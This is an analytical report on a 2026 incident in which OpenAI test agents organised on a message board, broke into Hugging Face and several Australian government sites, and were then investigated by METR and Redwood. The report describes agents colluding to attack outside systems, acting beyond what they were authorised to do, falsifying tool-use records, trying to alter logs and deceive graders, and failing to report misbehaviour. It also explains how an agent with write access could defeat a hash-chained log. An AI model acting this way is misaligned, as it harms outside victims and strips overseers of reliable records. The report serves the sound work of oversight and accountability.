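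The dates largely support the account by Nguyen and her colleagues, but it overstates what staff knew in June. It includes the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in its description of the June 27 alert, whereas METR's count covers July 8 to 13. It also says OpenAI's evaluations "allowed" agents onto the open web, which obscures the fact that OpenAI had tried to deny them access. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that the agents seem to have acted without express human instruction.

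That is the basis of the best reply to the Princeton argument. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that they shouldn't. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", and another said it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. The second agent paused until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In *The fix isn't hard*, written for DT Next, a former OpenAI safety employee points out that none of the 1,200 agents reported the misbehaviour to OpenAI. He concludes that AI is neither sentient nor "simply a tool of its wielder".

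On this view, the model's tendencies are a separate cause that needs its own remedy. A better on-call system can stop a run sooner, but the next model may have the same tendencies and may be used by a customer with no on-call team. Changing those tendencies requires changes to training. OpenAI says it is extending rewards for aligned behaviour across its training runs and setting thresholds for when it must step in over misbehaviour during training.

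The most useful evidence for separating the two accounts would come from varying the model while keeping the environment fixed, or the reverse. In the July tests, two models worked in the same environment under the same managers, and the research model did most of the damage, which suggests that the model mattered. But the comparison is weak because we don't know whether the two had similar numbers of agents, similar tasks and similar time to work on them. OpenAI's later experiments kept the model fixed and ran it with the instructions and software from its products. Attacks fell steeply, which suggests that the way people choose to run a model makes a large difference.

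Incidents at other companies are harder to interpret. According to the DT Next article, Anthropic and Meta found their own hacking incidents only after OpenAI's became public. When similar incidents happen under different managers, the models may share a flaw or the companies may share bad habits, but either way the companies failed to notice the problem.

To test the management account, investigators would need internal messages more than agent transcripts. They would want to know whom the May team told, what the June responders thought the scanning was, and whether anyone argued against restarting on July 7. They would also want to know what warnings the company received before training. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* refers to media reports that OpenAI had been told its training approach could lead to such an incident. If documents confirm these reports, some of the model's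 bad tendencies would also trace back to a management decision.

There is already some evidence of such a link. The agents that built the new message board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of that model's training runs, and that training reinforced this behaviour. Letting a test continue after a warning gives the agents more time to do harm, and letting a training run continue can also teach later agents to do it. The late-May observation may therefore have been the most valuable warning OpenAI received, even though little had gone wrong by then.

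Nguyen and her colleagues are right that people could have prevented this breach, and "rogue" is a poor word for an event that involved so many human decisions. I would not extend their objection to "misaligned", which describes something developers can measure and sometimes change. They also write that there is no evidence the agents "could not be controlled". That is fair for July, when OpenAI had barely tried to stop them before the breach, but it offers little reassurance about stronger models.

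### Executives, an independent stop and the board

OpenAI's planned protocol assigns teams to a response. Naming an executive for each major decision would make responsibility clearer, because two teams can each assume the other is handling a problem, and it is hard to question a team about why it let a run continue. However, an executive who expects to be blamed may stop too many runs. That seems tolerable for pauses of a few hours, but less so for a training run that takes months.

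The company should be able to stop a run without the research team's consent. The researchers understand the run best, but they also lose the most when it ends. OpenAI pages them together with safety and security staff, but its report does not specify what happens if they disagree. A sensible rule would let any of the three teams pause a run and require all three to agree before it restarts. This rule would risk losing some time to mistaken pauses, but it would make mistaken restarts less likely.

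Above these teams, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders, which judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Because the group only advises, someone else must make the decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight that OpenAI describes as independent. A board committee cannot respond to alarms as they happen, but it can set the rules for stopping, review the record of alerts that staff chose not to act on, and demand reasons for a restart.

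Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks whether OpenAI is keeping its restructuring promises, argues that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for these safety and security decisions. It says that state attorneys general secured commitments specifically about these decisions, and that they are the only area where the nonprofit kept full control.

Oversight also has to cover models used only inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing severe risks to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to those used internally. A board that relied on that process alone could hear little about a research model the company never meant to release.

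### Safety cases as a condition for starting

Under the arrangements of early July, work continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI partly reversed this in August. On August 18, it announced that it was keeping many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

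The safety cases OpenAI proposed in September would make this approach routine for large training runs, because a team would have to present its case before starting the run.

A safety case for the July 7 restart might have claimed that agents could not reach the internet, that staff would quickly notice if they did, that a particular person would then stop the run, and that OpenAI understood every earlier incident. The first claim would have looked reasonable after the repairs and proved false within a day. The last claim would have been more useful because, to support it, somebody would have had to ask other teams what they had seen, and might have heard about the message board.

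A team can write a confident safety case in good faith if nobody has told it the bad news. The July 5 leaders could have done this. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who did not write it, can search for evidence against it, and can refuse permission to start. Employees also need to be willing to tell that reviewer what they know.

### The dismissed researchers

A public dispute began in October over whether OpenAI's employees can safely act on an alarm, after the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

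Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and the researchers' open letter maintains that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI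 risks* (2026).

The letter also says that board members and senior executives knew about the outside contacts, and that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three deny being the source for a news article about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor.

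In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. OpenAI also agreed with the letter that models should stay monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

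The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not specified what the researchers did, and it may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. The researchers know what OpenAI told them, but they are inferring its motive. Nguyen and her colleagues call the dismissals "telling", which assumes more than outsiders can show.

In a similar dispute in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI safety researcher, said he received a formal warning after taking security concerns to the board, and that the company later cited those concerns when it fired him. OpenAI also alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, an allegation he disputed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

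Even if OpenAI's account of the October dismissals is accurate, an employee who sees something like the May message board now has to wonder which conversations might get them fired. The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases. It could publish rules on what staff may tell the board and outside assessors, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command review any dismissal that follows a safety report. Whistleblower laws, covered in a later section, protect some of these disclosures, but an employee deciding whether to mention a strange log entry is unlikely to check the law first.

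## Keeping the evidence and letting outsiders examine it

When employees stay quiet about a strange event, investigators have to rely on records. OpenAI's agents produced millions of records in July. Most were on OpenAI's own systems, where outsiders could not see them and agents may have been able to alter some.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

An investigator who wants to know what an agent did, and why nobody stopped it, needs six kinds of record.

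| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Which commands an agent issued, what came back, and what reasoning it wrote down | Whether the written reasoning was the real cause of its actions |
| Network logs | Which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data moved | What the data was for |
| Permission records | Which credential opened which system, and who granted it | Which agent acted, if several shared the credential |
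| Model versions | Which version ran and, if someone can still run it, how it behaves under other conditions | Why staff chose to use it |
| Test settings | The agents' instructions, the scoring method, and which safeguards were off | Whether staff understood the risk |
| Staff messages | Who knew what, when they knew it, and who decided to continue | What people only said aloud |

These records are most useful together. METR found from the transcripts that agents expected the automated scorer to read their work and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check. Someone with only the transcripts might have wrongly concluded that the check was running.

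Timing matters too, because blame often depends on whether a person could have acted before the damage occurred. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. OpenAI and Hugging Face still give times more than seven hours apart for what looks like the same step.

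Storage costs money, so companies delete routine logs on a schedule, often before anyone knows which ones will matter. OpenAI says the first file agents are known to have written to its package service dates from April 20. If the company had deleted logs after 90 days, it would have lost the record of that event on July 19, the day before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have lost logs from May 26, when staff saw agents messaging each other, two days before the first alert. These schedules are hypothetical, but they suggest that companies need to keep records of agent tests for many months.

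Investigators also need a chain of custody, which is a record of who has held a piece of evidence since its collection and what they did with it. OpenAI preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline on July 5. The chain of custody for the later message board has a gap, because OpenAI made the copy that METR studied on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running the board. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the board much, since it never saw one succeed in deleting a message, but it had no transcripts from July 19 and couldn't rule out that they had.

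### A log that reveals tampering

Engineers can make alterations to a log easier to detect with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and even a small change to the text almost certainly produces a different one. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hash of entry *n* is therefore *hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*, which depends on everything recorded up to that point.

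Suppose a log records how many outside connections an agent made in each of three hours: 2, 40 and 5. Let each hour's simplified hash be the last three digits of 17 × connections + 31 × previous hash, starting from 000.

| Entry | Connections | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 000 | 34 + 0 = 34 | 034 |
| 2 | 40 | 034 | 680 + 1,054 = 1,734 | 734 |
| 3 | 5 | 734 | 85 + 22,754 = 22,839 | 839 |

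If the agent changes the 40 to a 4, the second entry's hash becomes 122. The third entry still lists the previous hash as 734, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. But an agent that can write to the whole log can replace the 734 with 122 and recalculate the third entry's hash, which becomes 867. The log will then pass the check even though the second entry is false.

Only someone who had recorded the original final hash, 839, could detect the change. The log, or at least its latest hash, therefore has to be kept outside the agent's reach. An outside copy of the final hash also reveals deletions, because removing the third entry leaves a valid two-entry chain that ends in 734 instead of 839.

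The toy formula is much too weak for real use, because an entry of 1,040 connections in the second hour would give the same hash as an entry of 40. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published two different texts with the same hash.

METR reports that some July agents tried to alter or delete log files in their own containers, although they recognised that the authoritative copy was probably elsewhere. METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting its transcript afterwards.

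Hashing doesn't help if an entry is false from the start. About 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed contained falsified records of tool use. If an agent makes 40 connections but gets the log to record 4, the hash chain will preserve the false count. Catching this requires comparing the entry with a record from a separate system, such as the network filter's count.

The same method can guard against a dishonest developer. A company could send its latest hash to an outside body every hour. This would give away no trade secrets, since nobody could reconstruct the log from the hash, but the outside body could detect it if the company rewrote its log after an incident. The company could still choose not to log something.

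### Working out whose agent it was

Attribution means identifying who or what was behind an action. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence for this because it recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. Its investigators sorted the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary Schneier reproduced.

Hugging Face used AI to do this in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

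When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download. A victim's logs can show which commands arrived and from which machine, but many models could write the same commands. In July the source machines were misleading too, because the agents had worked through other people's accounts and computers.

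OpenAI had the evidence that Hugging Face lacked. On July 20, Hugging Face reported two more matches besides the stolen credentials the two companies had in common. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the outside storage account that the agents had used. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, but together they made OpenAI's involvement very likely. Access to OpenAI's transcripts later allowed METR to attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

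Victims of future attacks will often be unable to identify the agent responsible, as Hugging Face was, and only the developer will be able to match the attack to its logs. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17. If OpenAI had searched its own records for traffic to Hugging Face then, it might have found the connection three days sooner. Developers could run this search whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified agent. The victim would only have to share a list of addresses, accounts and times. This would not help if the attacker were running a downloaded model on private machines, because no developer would have the logs.

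### The legal duty to preserve records

Under US law, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it. A company's lawyers usually issue a litigation hold, a written instruction telling employees which records to keep. They also identify the people and systems likely to have those records and turn off automatic deletion. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't expect litigation after July 20, when it told Hugging Face that its agents had probably been involved in the break-in.

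Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens if a party loses electronic records in a federal case; state courts have their own rules. It applies only if the party had a duty to preserve the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, but no more than necessary. More severe penalties require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume the same, or decide the case against the party that lost it.

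Suppose a developer's chat system automatically deletes the messages that its on-call staff exchanged during an alert. If the recipients have copies, Rule 37(e) imposes no penalty. If nobody has a copy because the lawyers forgot to turn off deletion, the judge might let the claimant tell the jury about the loss. If an executive kept deletion on to hide the messages, the company could lose the case. But the executive's intent is hard to prove, so a company with very damaging messages could still be better off losing them.

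The rule also gives a developer no reason to create records, because it covers only the loss of records that already exist.

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of evidence. Some concern the July intrusion, including how OpenAI discovered it and the company's internal reviews and public statements. Others cover any earlier unauthorised access by an OpenAI model, notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, complaints about weak safeguards, and everyone involved in or aware of these matters. They warned that failing to keep the material could lead to sanctions if a lawsuit followed.

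Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, called the letter formal legal notice. Its main effect was to make it almost impossible for OpenAI to claim later that it had not expected legal action. The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over. The states' power to compel answers came from subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced subpoenas on August 24, and California also used them, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

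The attorneys general relied on press reports, including one that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If that report is right, the states may be asking for records that never existed.

### Privacy and the danger of keeping the model

Keeping all the evidence creates security and privacy risks. Agents' transcripts can include passwords, private files and other people's messages. The July message board held working Hugging Face credentials, and the agents had also copied rows from private datasets. The longer a developer keeps this material, the more time a thief has to steal it, and the people whose data it contains never agreed to its collection.

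Most of this risk is manageable for test records. The owners of stolen credentials can replace them, which makes the old copies useless. A developer can seal the full transcript, give most investigators a copy with personal details removed, and log everyone who opens the original. The July agents were working on benchmark tasks rather than customers' business, so keeping ordinary test transcripts for a long time would reveal little about anyone's private life.

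The case for keeping everything is weaker once customers use the agents, because keeping every session for a year would mean storing huge amounts of medical, legal and commercial information in case a few sessions turn out to matter. A sensible compromise would be to keep customer transcripts briefly, keep less revealing records such as network logs for longer, and preserve the full transcript only after an alert or complaint. This policy would lose some evidence, particularly of harm that nobody noticed at the time.

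The model is evidence, and the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the "pre-release model". OpenAI has kept the model, but in a form that nobody can readily use. It moved the files to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations, and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't run the model.

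Deleting the model would remove the risk of it being stolen or escaping again. It would also permanently destroy the best means of testing why the model behaved as it did, because repeating the training run would not produce exactly the same model. Investigators with a working copy could change the instructions, the difficulty of the task or the presence of other agents and see which changes stopped the attack. They could also test whether the agents would have done something worse in another setting, which they cannot learn from transcripts of one incident.

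OpenAI was right to lock the model away in July, while the company was still finding compromised systems, but keeping it locked away permanently is harder to justify. Investigators could run a few copies on machines with no network connection, using saved versions of the July environment. OpenAI and an outside custodian could each hold part of the key, so that neither could start the model alone. This would still carry some risk, but much less than running tens of thousands of agents in a research cluster.

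The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it shows it can run them responsibly. Reproducing the July incident would be such a test, so investigators would probably want the states' agreement first.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, have examined the agents' behaviour using OpenAI's own records. Their July 29 agreement with OpenAI set out seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they wrote down, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates to be covered, June 26 to July 13.

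The researchers initially had two days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

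The extra visits made a large difference. For the first two, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. It already had some of these, so its total rose to about 1,300. The new selection was much better, because choosing transcripts by signs of an attack makes attacking look more common than it was. Cotra said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that some big findings, such as the complex way the agents organised themselves, came only on the last day.

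The researchers checked how complete the data was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, which reduced coverage of actual activity to a little over 90%.

The sample is still limited because it contains only agents that took part in the board or showed signs of the intrusion, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined the attack. This shows how strongly agents followed each other once they were in contact, but most agents never joined the board, so it does not show that 90% of all agents would attack an outside company.

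The researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of which was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive.

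Using Sol also created a conflict of interest, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any lying. It would have been useful to have another company's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts as a check, though OpenAI would have had to allow that model into a secure setting.

These weaknesses have less effect on the number of agents on the board, which is fairly reliable because simple text searches could find them. METR's view that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer depends more on which passages Sol selected for the researchers. The researchers read many striking passages themselves, which makes the view plausible but doesn't settle their disagreement with Hugging Face about the agents' motive.

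### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates and controlled the records. It could also remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms of their work. Their private report included more than 100 quotations from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property. METR was allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, and wrote that OpenAI had not, apart from redactions that the report points out.

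Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". The agreed dates did not include the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19, which he thinks is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticised the short visits and the reliance on AI analysis. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the facts the article cites come largely from METR's own report.

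The investigators disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions openly. An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations.

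The findings give some support to this defence. METR published many embarrassing facts, including that agents had recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. An investigator trying only to please OpenAI would have left more out. The greater problem is that the investigators had no authority to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the alerts or its repairs, the subjects on which OpenAI has most reason to fear blame.

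OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, but OpenAI's report describes the firm as one of several experts "retained to assist counsel". US companies often arrange forensic work through their lawyers so they can argue that the results are legally privileged, meaning that opponents have no right to see them. Courts sometimes reject this argument, but either way, a review for a company's lawyers does not replace one that the public can read.

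METR and Redwood had more access but less freedom to publish in their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which overlapped with this investigation. Each sent a researcher who could see internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed material, according to The Straits Times.

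On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on the six-day visit. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

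Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will still choose which staff Apollo can talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Mother Jones and Zvi point out that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September, although Zvi considers the four organisations good choices. The restriction on staff matters most for investigating an incident. An assessor could learn a lot about a model from its training data, but would need to talk to the people on call to find out why the June 27 run continued.

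### What air-accident investigators can do

METR has proposed that developers log every case of serious agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask how far the misbehaviour went, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To find out, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the resulting model still misbehaved.

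METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to give the public basic facts sooner. By this standard, its work on the July incident was an initial inquiry. METR did not look for the cause in training because that was outside the agreed scope.

Air-accident investigation is an obvious comparison. Its main advantage is that the airline does not decide whether one takes place. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes must start an inquiry. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, does this under powers set by law. In METR's proposal, as in July, the process begins with a developer that has noticed a problem and is willing to give outsiders access, so less willing developers could avoid an investigation.

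The NTSB also takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, and it can demand documents and testimony. The airline and manufacturer help because their engineers know the aircraft best, but they work under the agency's direction. This arrangement is a good answer to the worry that outsiders don't understand frontier models well enough to investigate them. OpenAI's researchers could explain their systems to investigators without choosing which transcripts the investigators read.

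The NTSB then writes and publishes its own report. The companies can suggest findings but have no right to remove the ones they dislike. The law protects some sensitive material. For example, the agency may publish a written transcript of relevant cockpit conversation, but not the recording. AI investigators would need similar limits, since details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers and training methods have commercial value. Importantly, the companies would not decide what to withhold. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues in The Indian Express that nuclear and aviation companies also care about intellectual property, yet outsiders can inspect their systems.

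The comparison with plane crashes has weaknesses. An agent's misbehaviour, unlike a crash, may stay hidden until somebody reads the logs. Serious incidents may also be far more common than airliner crashes. In its May 2026 study of four developers, METR documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, too many to spend months investigating each one. An agency would need a threshold for opening an inquiry, such as unauthorised access to an outsider's systems or loss of control over a group of agents. It would also need a rule for which country leads, since a company in one country can run agents that break into servers in several others.

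Aviation investigators also aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, and US law bars claimants from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can still sue and gather their own evidence, but companies have less reason to fight the investigators over the report's wording. A developer that voluntarily invites researchers in has no such protection, and anything the researchers publish may help the people suing it. OpenAI received the states' preservation letter after METR's first visit and still invited the team back twice with more data. Another developer's lawyers might well advise against that.

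## Warning and helping the people affected

An investigation can take months, but an organisation that an AI agent has attacked needs help within hours or days. A developer that discovers such an attack can tell a regulator, the affected organisation or the public. People often call any of these "disclosure", but each audience needs different information. A regulator looks for dangerous patterns and decides whether to step in. The affected organisation has to repair its systems and find out what the agent took. Members of the public want to know whether they are at risk and whether they can trust the developer. Telling one audience does little for the others unless somebody passes the information on.

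### The Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme. It was still June 18 in California, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has used that date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then got both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

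Most of what outsiders know about the response comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, 29 days later and 83 days after the intrusion.

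The email went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

OpenAI had apologised publicly by September 29, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6 that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least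 five Australian federal and state government websites.

### Telling a regulator

California's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law as enacted covers four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
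- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident involving the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

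New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. Under the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15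 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or knowing enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
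| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Must the developer tell the victim? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
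| Deadline after discovery on August 12 | August 27 | August 15 | August 17, for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority such as the police.

The two state reports need only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports under the EU Code must cover more, including who was harmed, the chain of events and what the company has done in response. The root-cause analysis can follow. The company must send updates on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

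In each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which OpenAI far exceeds. The company told Australians it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misaligned activity, so California's maximum penalty for one unreported incident equals the cost of about two days of that search.

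If OpenAI had owed a report on the Medicare breach, its September 10 email would have missed all of these deadlines, even if it had gone to the right regulator. But OpenAI probably did not owe one in California, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. It probably would not have owed one under New York's law either, had that law been in force. New York's 72-hour deadline looks much stricter than California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats it as one of the main differences between the two laws, but the difference would not matter here if neither law covers the incident.

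The EU Code comes closest to covering it. If the portal had belonged to an EU government, a regulator could have argued that this was a serious cybersecurity breach and that OpenAI had to report it by August 17. OpenAI could have replied that its agent did too little for the breach to count as serious, or that the Act covers only models that companies place on the European market, not internal research agents.

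The Hugging Face intrusion fits the state definitions better. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive automated graders, and some tried to alter logs. ExploitGym tested hacking skill, not whether agents would subvert OpenAI's own controls. California would still have to show that the agents' behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If it did, and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the report was due by August 4.

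Even a timely report to California might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lets state officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention victims or foreign governments. The RAISE Act is a little more flexible because it allows New York's office to share reports with "other governmental entities", but that doesn't include a private company like Hugging Face.

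### Telling the affected organisation

Data-breach laws are the obvious source of a duty to warn victims. They generally require an organisation that holds personal data to tell the people concerned, and often a regulator, after someone gains unauthorised access to it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation normally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, and must also tell individuals if the risk to them is high. Regulators can fine organisations that fail to do this, and people who suffer harm can sometimes sue. In California, for instance, customers can seek damages if a business injures them by violating the state's breach-notification law.

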